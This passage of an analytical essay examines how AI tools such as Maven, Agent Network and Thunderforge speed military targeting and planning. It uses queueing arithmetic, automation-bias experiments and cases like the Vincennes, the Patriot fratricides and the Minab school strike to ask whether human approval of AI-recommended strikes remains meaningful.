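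CSIS's most striking evidence on productivity comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24. Using Maven, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it leaves out the engineers who keep Maven running. CSIS also asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

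Maven has since added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Officers can ask them questions in plain English and use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced image models for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without saying which steps they cover.

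The language models also created a new problem with their supplier, the AI company Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said he couldn't simply switch on other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

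### Options "within seconds"

In Maven's public demonstrations, a person starts by picking a detection on the map. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is meant to search without being asked. It uses agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into "clearly presented options" for commanders within seconds. The software builds on Palantir's work for Maven and the work of Lumbra, a smaller company that makes tools for coordinating agents.

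The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision, which would keep a human in the loop. But the statement does not cover how much the software determines what the commander sees. If agents find 40 vehicles and present only the three that rank highest, the commander selects a target after the software has excluded the other 37. Watson argues that AI decision aids in general increasingly determine which targets get priority and which courses of action look feasible before anyone exercises judgement.

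"Within seconds" also describes only how fast options appear. The Pentagon's announcement includes no test results, though it promises testing during development. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a defence intelligence security official outside the programme praised the opportunities agents offer but admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's general AI platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents, for tasks as ordinary as searching the US legal code.

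### Chinese and Ukrainian systems

Ukraine's best-known command software is Delta, a shared digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and observers so that units see the same enemy positions. Many Ukrainian artillery crews also use Kropyva, tablet software that plots targets and calculates firing data. Both grew out of volunteer projects after Russia's first invasion in 2014. They save time mainly by connecting units, so that a gun crew can get coordinates on a tablet instead of waiting for someone to read them out over the radio.

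Less is public about Chinese software than about Chinese doctrine. Watson describes what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized warfare", which applies AI to command systems and operational planning as well as to weapons. PLA writers stress combining data, automating command and improving "battlefield cognition". They want to orient and act before the enemy can respond effectively, which is very close to Boyd's thinking. These writings are good evidence of what Chinese planners want, but not of how fast a Chinese headquarters works.

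### People against machines

The US Air Force has made the most detailed public comparisons. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and software teams had a week or two to build a tool for one part of that job. American and allied personnel then worked through simulated problems.

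| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Write courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber |
| People alone | Baseline for comparison | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options valid |
| With AI | Decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid options | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% valid for the best tool |

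In the first experiment, the battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the sevenfold gain may have come from practice. To separate the effect of practice from that of the software, half the crews would have to start with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that errors were about as common with software as with people.

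The second experiment showed the largest speed difference, with software writing options about 400 times faster than people, based on figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance, which is consistent with Claude's statement if people also made mistakes. Henley also reports that in one case 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about three of the ten options a commander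 receives in eight seconds would be flawed but look plausible.

In the third experiment, the best tool reached 97 percent, about twice the human score, which seems to answer that worry. Henley reports these figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce. But the experiment compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish an average for the tools. An average would be a fairer guide to what a headquarters could expect from a tool it had not yet tried.

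Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, for people who had mostly trained in air operations. One participant had only two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, but people under stress forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data, and staff added the effects of weather by hand.

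The result still has some value, because tired people would also face unfamiliar problems in a real war. But the software did better in the experiment partly because it remembered the 20-page briefing better, and that briefing was complete and correct. In war, part of the briefing may be missing or false.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that crews can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one of them instant would save less than 8 percent of the time. The Air Force addressed this in May 2026 with an experiment called MASH, which combined identifying objects, matching forces to them and writing courses of action in one workflow. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the tool let his team finish five or six taskings in the 50 to 60 minutes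 that one had taken. A gain of that size across three steps is more persuasive than a 400-fold gain in one, although it is one officer's account and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the newest DASH round, describes rules of engagement that changed during the scenario but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

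### Planning a campaign

Planning a whole campaign at a theatre headquarters can take up to two years, according to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), whereas battle managers plan for the next few minutes or hours. Scale AI is building Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, for work such as allocating resources across a theatre, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge that year in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which its staff faces a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). In January 2026, Scale AI said testing was under way at both commands.

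Thunderforge is mainly meant to help staffs compare plans faster. The US military has hundreds of simulation models, but most need specialists to run them and can take days, so modelling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner types a question in ordinary language. AI agents then run a simulator, read the results, write a report, and can start another run with different assumptions. Scale AI says this lets staffs test courses of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months.

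That would be an improvement in a crisis, but more runs don't correct a mistaken assumption that they all share. If a model has the enemy defending a port and the enemy abandons it, every run will contain the same error. A planner also has to know which assumptions to vary, and the specialists supplied much of that knowledge under the old system.

The US Army's staff college ran a small test of similar agents on another platform, Palantir Vantage. In the test, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026), 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way while two did so with AI. Mission analysis is the stage when a staff works out its tasks, constraints, risks and likely enemy actions. The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours in total. The other two spent an hour setting up their agents and an hour generating the products, or roughly 4 person-hours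 in total.

Weist and Kepley put the AI briefing at 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. Its problem and mission statements were clearer than the students' own, but the agents could describe enemy positions only in words, and their analysis of the enemy and terrain scored 30 percent. The briefing also lacked risk assessments because the students had left gaps in their instructions. The percentages are rough, since they come from a single trial and the paper doesn't say who did the scoring. It is still plausible that two people with AI can produce most of a staff's text very quickly, but need someone else to draw the maps and check for omissions.

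### Counting targets in Iran

The largest wartime test so far is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but gives no figure for the earlier limit. The first day is also a poor test of speed because planners can choose fixed targets, such as air bases, months in advance.

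A figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days has circulated for the campaign. Stanley's testimony to the subcommittee on 14 May supports the number of targets. He said that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets", which refers to targets struck rather than targets that software had processed or proposed. He gave the period only as "just weeks", so his testimony doesn't confirm the 38 days. He also didn't say how many of those targets US forces could have struck without Maven, or how many were the right ones, which is an important question given the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

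If the 38-day figure is correct, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. After the first day's 1,000, the average was about 325 a day, a third of the opening rate. Maven probably did not become slower, since Stanley reported four times as many users and eight times as much AI data use each day. More likely, US forces had worked through the targets they had prepared, had fewer aircraft and weapons available, or chose to strike less.

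Stanley also gave two measures of speed. He said the software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that it had reduced the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". The first might describe finding one target and listing the weapons for it, and the second getting several headquarters to agree. Stanley did not define either measure, and he runs the office responsible for Maven. The second figure is probably the better guide to how fast a large force can act, because a strike often needs tanker aircraft, escorts and airspace that other units also want.

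### Where the bottleneck moves

Scale AI compares an advantage in decision speed to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the opponent. The comparison works when the staff is the slowest part of a force. Once missiles, aircraft or reviewers are slower than the staff, the force chooses its next moves sooner but must still wait to make them.

The second DASH experiment shows that checking AI-generated solutions can become the slowest part of planning. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 of them. A staff would therefore look at only the top few and depend on the software's ranking.

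The same thing can happen with targets. Suppose software passes 100 possible targets an hour to a team that can properly review 20. After five hours, 400 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 20 hours. By then, many of the mobile targets will have moved. The headquarters can add reviewers, raise the threshold for what the software passes on, or spend less time on each target.

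Munitions are also limited. Striking 13,000 targets takes roughly 13,000 weapons or more, and better software can avoid wasting them but can't replace them. The force also has to assess every strike, or it may hit a wreck twice and leave a working launcher alone. Drones that are busy finding new targets aren't available for these assessments.

Even a force that removes all these bottlenecks may not win sooner. The number of targets struck measures effort, and an enemy can repair damage, disperse, replace its losses or keep fighting. Stanley told the subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the early days of Epic Fury, when Maven was helping US forces hit targets at a record rate. Iran could evidently still retaliate, and it chose to attack the kind of facility AI depends on.

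Speed matters most when a target is about to disappear. If the launcher in the example stays under the trees for 90 minutes, a staff working by hand is half an hour too late to hit it, while a staff with AI hits it with 29 minutes to spare. Both staffs can hit a bridge, because it stays in place. If the launcher leaves after 60 minutes, even the staff with AI is a minute late. That headquarters could move its missiles closer or keep an armed aircraft overhead, but both take time and put equipment at risk. It could also cut a minute from the 20 that its reviewers and commander use, which requires no new equipment and can start with the next target.

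## How much time is left for a human decision

Saving a minute on one launcher does little to help the officers who review targets, because a headquarters with AI usually sends them more than one target. Requests keep arriving, and each has to wait for the ones ahead of it. A target may leave during that wait as easily as during the decision.

### The officer as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the total time. Suppose one officer approves strikes and takes 4 minutes over each on average, so the officer can make 15 decisions an hour. If μ is the number of decisions the officer can make in an hour and λ is the number of requests that arrive, the average time from a request's arrival to its decision, in hours, is:

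T = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 12 requests an hour, T is 20 minutes, so a decision that takes four minutes to make comes back 20 minutes after the request, on average. At 14 requests an hour, T rises to an hour, and at 15 or more the backlog grows without limit. In the same model, the share of decisions that take longer than a time t to come back is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The last column of the table uses a decision window of 10 minutes.

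| Requests per hour | Officer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Decisions that miss a 10-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 min | 22% |
| 10 | 67% | 12 min | 43% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 min | 61% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 min | 85% |
| 15 or more | 100% | No stable value | Nearly all, in time |

An officer who is idle for a fifth of the hour still answers most requests too late because idle time can't be saved for when requests pile up. If five requests arrive together at 9:30, having been idle at 9:00 doesn't help the officer answer them sooner.

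The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that decision times vary widely around their average (many short ones and a few very long ones), that the officer takes requests in order, that nobody withdraws one, and that the rates hold long enough for the queue to settle. A real headquarters breaks all of these assumptions. If every decision took exactly 4 minutes, the average time from request to decision would fall from 20 minutes to 12 at 12 requests an hour, and from 60 to 32 at 14. Bursts of requests, such as when a satellite pass reveals a dozen vehicles at once, would lengthen it. A short surge creates only a limited backlog. Two hours at 20 requests an hour leave about ten waiting, which a quiet hour would mostly clear. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but the steep rise near full capacity appears in almost any version of the model.

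At 12 requests an hour, adding a second officer to the same queue cuts the average time between request and decision from 20 minutes to just under 5. But if headquarters responds by sending 28 requests an hour instead of 14, the average goes back up to 31 minutes. The two officers also have to apply the same standard and each know what the other has approved, or they may send two missiles to one launcher.

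Sorting requests by urgency doesn't add capacity. Suppose 3 of the 12 requests each hour are urgent and go to the front of the queue, but the officer finishes any decision already begun before turning to them. Urgent requests then take 8 minutes on average and the others take 24, so the average across all requests is still 20 minutes. Sorting is worth doing if the others can wait, but it gives a good deal of power to the person or software that labels requests urgent.

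Approving requests in batches adds capacity if the requests have something in common. An officer who can review five similar targets together in 10 minutes can handle 30 an hour. At 12 requests an hour, however, a target waits an average of 10 minutes for its batch to fill and another 10 for the review, so batching does not speed up decisions. If the officer misunderstands what the five targets are, the mistake applies to all of them.

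### Three ways out of overload

If 20 requests an hour keep arriving and the headquarters can't add officers, it has three options.

The headquarters can drop some targets without reviewing them. Dropping 5 an hour cuts the load to 15, but the queue is still unstable. To get back to an average of 20 minutes, the headquarters must drop 8 of the 20. This preserves the quality of each review, but an enemy launcher may fire because nobody approved it as a target in time.

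The officer can spend less time checking each request. To keep the average time from request to decision at 20 minutes when 20 requests arrive an hour, the officer must decide each one in 2.6 minutes instead of 4. At 100 requests an hour, the officer has 35 seconds for each.

It can instead approve by exception, which means each strike goes ahead after a set time unless the officer stops it. This arrangement is called having a human "on the loop", and crews of automated air defences already use it against missiles. Any request the officer doesn't reach in time becomes a strike that nobody has examined. An officer who can review 15 requests an hour would leave at least 5 of the 20 unexamined.

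Checking each request less carefully is probably the most tempting option, because the rules still require a person's approval, the officer still gives it, and no targets pile up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and that an officer with 4 minutes for each one catches 80 percent of the errors. At 12 requests an hour, the officer approves about one bad strike every eight hours. At 100 requests an hour, the officer has about 35 seconds for each. If that is enough to catch only 10 percent of the errors, the officer approves 4.5 bad strikes an hour, more than 37 times as many as before, from about 8 times as many requests.

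### Approval in name only

An officer's approval protects people only if the officer would sometimes refuse. The officer needs enough time to examine the recommendation, other information to check it against, and the freedom to refuse without having to justify the delay. Without these, the rules still require human approval, but that approval makes no difference to what the force attacks.

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known alleged case. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked men in Gaza as suspected militants and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Just Security, a website on national security law, cites the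 reporting that operators often treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision, and warns that such reliance undermines the safeguard that human control is supposed to provide.

One way to test whether human review is meaningful is to look at how often reviewers approve the software's output. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the current software, but if reviewers had approved 99 percent of the output from a system with that record, their review would plainly have been a formality. A better test is to insert known errors into the output and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already do this by projecting false images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

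### Experiments on machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first choice, many received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. The experimenters varied how thoroughly they said the source of the suggestion had been tested, and measured how often participants changed their answer.

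People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People also relied on advice more when the task was hard. If officers follow the same pattern, a short course that leaves them confident but not expert could make them more prone to this bias. But the participants were members of the public, and none of them would bear responsibility for shooting down an aircraft.

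Also in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed 558 participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to decide from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

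Some of the newer evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases after completing 20 hours of training in AI. Despite this training, those whose chatbot advice contained planted errors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received error-free advice.

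These results make it reasonable to expect automation bias by default, but none of their rates can be assumed to hold in a military headquarters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military system often don't apply to another, since a program that summarises intelligence and one that recommends targets fail in different ways. A 7 percent rate for tumour images can't be used to estimate how often an officer would accept a bad target. The pathology result does complicate the usual claim that haste causes automation bias. Haste may matter more because it leaves no time to limit the damage from that bias.

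### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The wartime record includes people who trusted a machine that was wrong, and others who misread a machine that was right.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft gave no friendly reply to the battery's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They also lacked some of their communications equipment, which limited what they knew about the surrounding airspace. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

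The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had designed the system to face. But the board counted only nine missile attacks in Iraq, against about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would then have been false, even though the system almost never made such mistakes.

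On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had associated the track with a military identification code. The US Navy's investigation attributed the error to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

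In Boyd's terms, the observation was sound but the orientation was wrong. More time might have helped, since reading the altitude twice would have shown that it was rising. But time alone would not have been enough if everyone kept expecting an attack. The two cases also show why it is hard to write a rule for how far crews should trust their machines. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crews had trusted their machine less, and the airliner might have survived if the *Vincennes* crew had trusted theirs more. A person adds safety by knowing when to trust the machine, and that is hard to work out in a minute.

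### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, near an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to the television station KEYT.

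American responsibility is well supported, but the military had still not officially acknowledged it in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In March, a US official and another source confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to US forces and to an intelligence error. According to Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command conducted an independent review, and lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

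Reports are fairly consistent that the error began with outdated intelligence. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been updated. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays what three sources told CNN: officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school.

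The part AI played is much less certain. Officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons throughout the campaign (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in the unreleased review, listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. That summary comes from a partisan newsletter (Erfan 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*), whose headline mentions only AI.

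In March, however, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. Both accounts could be true. If Maven ranked an outdated record as designed, the software did not malfunction, but people may still have relied on it for a check it never made.

No public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building in an image, or that software launched the strike without a person's approval. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, since that is the stated policy, but he was not reporting a finding. It is also unknown who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, what the screen showed, and whether a staff working without Maven would have caught the mistake. Some of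 this may never become public. Tech Policy Press reported that the department, when questioned about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

The *Vincennes* crew in 1988 and the Patriot crews in 2003 thought that something was about to hit them. The target at Minab was a building, which could not move, so planners could have checked it weeks before the war or left it off the first day's list. Spending 4 minutes on each of the opening day's 1,000 targets would have taken one officer almost 67 hours, but commanders chose that number and that day. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, the commanders mostly caused the shortage of time themselves.

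Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, according to The Decoder. This could work well, because if the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, an officer could spend 4 minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. But CNN reports that the targeting software already had alerts and that people overrode them. A flag would be harder to ignore if it stopped the strike until someone cleared it.

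### The hearing and the bill

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives with no power to pass bills, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told members human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI increasingly recommends the targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Their concern covered both software that advises people and weapons that choose their own targets.

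The Pentagon had no witness on the list, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had already stated the Pentagon's position in a video during the war. Newswav quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This doesn't contradict the witnesses, because a person can make every final decision and still have only 35 seconds for each.

In July three members of the House introduced a bill that partly addresses this problem. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", oversight alone would meet the first requirement, and "oversight" could cover an officer who only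 has a veto. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) welcomes the question the bill raises but argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

The verification rule is the more useful half, but it would slow decisions. If the extra check adds 2 minutes to a 4-minute decision, the officer can handle only 10 requests an hour instead of 15, which is too few if 12 arrive each hour. Commanders would then have to accept fewer strikes or add staff. The rule might also have missed the Minab error, because the old record could have counted as a non-AI source. A second source would have caught the error only if it was recent and did not come from that record.

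### When AI gives time back

Supporters of these systems reply that AI can lighten the approving officer's workload as well as add to it. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. AI also replaces tedious work that involves little judgement, such as copying coordinates between systems.

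Suppose 2.5 of the officer's 4 minutes go on finding maps, images and the positions of friendly units, and 1.5 on judging the target. If software cuts the search to half a minute, each decision takes 2 minutes and the officer can make 30 an hour. In the queue model, at 12 requests an hour, the average time to a decision then falls from 20 minutes to 3.3. Alternatively, the officer could still take 4 minutes per decision and spend 3.5 of them judging the target instead of 1.5.

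Both gains depend on the number of requests. At 27 an hour, the average is back to 20 minutes, and at 30 the backlog grows without limit. AI therefore frees time only while requests rise by less than capacity does, and the same software that helps the officer clear requests also finds more targets to approve. The faster synchronisation of targeting that Stanley reported does not show whether approving officers now have more or less time for each target.

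It also matters which work the software removes. Copying a grid reference from one screen to another is safe to automate. But an analyst who opens last month's photograph of a building may notice a playground, even though that step looks just as routine. According to Erfan's newsletter, Maven did work for the strike on Minab that used to take analysts hours. If analysts used to spend some of those hours looking at the site afresh, Maven saved time partly by removing that check.

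A commander can protect the gain by setting a minimum review time and limiting the flow of requests to match. If one officer spends at least 4 minutes reviewing each request, and requests are to be decided in 20 minutes on average, including waiting, the officer can take at most 12 an hour. The headquarters has to hold or drop any requests above that limit.

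## What AI does to the fog of war

Four minutes of review does little good if the information on the officer's screen is wrong. Armies have always worked with reports that are partly missing, late or false, which soldiers call the fog of war. AI reduces this uncertainty in some ways and adds to it in others.

The idea of the fog of war goes back to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* was published after his death. He wrote that three quarters of the factors behind action in war lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. He also described friction, the small mishaps that make real war different from war on paper. In one of his examples, fog stops a report from reaching the general, and rain makes a battalion march for eight hours instead of three. Friction adds to uncertainty because the general expects the battalion five hours before it arrives.

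Clausewitz thought most reports in war were unreliable, so he did not expect more of them to solve the problem. He relied instead on *coup d'œil* (French for "glance"), a commander's ability to grasp a situation quickly from incomplete evidence. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) stresses that he saw this ability as partly talent and partly the product of practice. If it does depend on practice, officers who let software interpret every situation may lose the skill they need when the software is wrong.

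### The promise of the 1990s

After the quick American victory over Iraq in 1991, some officers came to believe technology could remove much of the fog of war. Their best-known spokesman was Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996) described a network that would join sensors, command systems and precision weapons. Sensors would find the enemy, computers would match forces to targets, and the sensors would then report what each strike had done. Owens expected this to give American forces "dominant battle space knowledge", including knowledge of the opponent's plans.

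The foreword to Libicki and Johnson (1995), *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, suggested that American forces might soon "see almost everything worth seeing". Owens was more careful, denying that the system offered omniscience and arguing that the side with less fog than its opponent would win. In his introduction to the same book, he limited the advantage to the period when the United States had such a system and its opponent did not. That condition no longer holds in Ukraine, where both armies watch the front with drones.

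Owens also answered the objection that an enemy could attack the network. He thought communications equipment was becoming harder to interfere with and that spare connections would let the system "gracefully degrade". The Starlink failure of July 2025 is a warning about relying on spare connections, because every connection depended on the same software.

By 2000 Owens had published a book called *Lifting the Fog of War*. McMaster (2003), then a US Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in *Crack in the Foundation* that the belief that information technology would lift the fog was unfounded. Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, objected that people with the same excellent data still disagree. Financial traders, for example, watch the same prices, yet some want to sell while others want to buy.

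Schrage's best evidence is an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board, although an American radar aircraft was watching the area. The helicopters' identification equipment apparently did not work, and an experienced pilot mistook them for enemy aircraft. The radar crew seldom trained together, and planners seldom combined the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's missions. Better sensors alone would not have fixed most of these faults.

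### Missing data and old data

AI affects four kinds of uncertainty differently, so it is more useful to separate them than to treat fog as a single quantity that technology could reduce, as Owens did.

| Uncertainty | Example | What AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Nobody has reported from a wood. | Search every image that arrives and suggest where to look next | No program can find what no sensor recorded. |
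| Old data | A photograph of a launcher is ten minutes old. | Process images sooner and estimate where the launcher went | Links add delay, and the driver may take an unlikely route. |
| False data | The launcher is made of wood. | Compare reports from different kinds of sensor | Several reports may share one error. |
| Unknown intentions | An army gathers near a border. | Find movements that came before earlier attacks | The enemy may be bluffing or still undecided. |

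AI helps most with missing data when an image exists but no analyst has had time to look at it, and less when the image never arrives. Suppose a commander thinks there is an even chance that a launcher is hiding in a wood, and the software finds such launchers 80 percent of the time. If the software finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17 percent. If jamming has blocked half the images, the software would find the launcher only 40 percent of the time, so an empty result leaves the chance at about 38 percent. The map looks the same in both cases, so the commander needs to see which areas the sensors have covered, especially as an enemy is likely to jam most heavily around whatever it wants to hide.

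Old data lose value faster than people tend to expect. If a vehicle can move at speed v in any direction, then after a time t it could be anywhere within an area of:

A = π(vt)²

At 40 km/h, a vehicle can travel about 670 metres in one minute, so it could be anywhere within about 1.4 square kilometres. After ten minutes it could be 6.7 km away, and the area to search would be about 140 square kilometres. A drone whose camera covers a square 500 metres across would need about 6 views to search the first area and about 560 to search the second. The vehicle would keep moving during the search.

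Software that cuts the delay from ten minutes to one reduces the search area a hundredfold, which is a strong argument for AI. But if jamming then delays the report by another three minutes, the area grows sixteenfold, to about 22 square kilometres.

The formula gives an upper limit, because vehicles can't cross rivers and usually keep to roads. On a single straight road, the vehicle could be anywhere on a 1.3 km stretch after one minute and a 13 km stretch after ten, so the search grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Software can use maps and past movements to narrow the area further, but a driver who expects this may choose a less likely route. The map should show the vehicle's position as an estimate. If it uses the same symbol for a vehicle a drone can see and one whose position the software has guessed, a commander may fire at an empty road.

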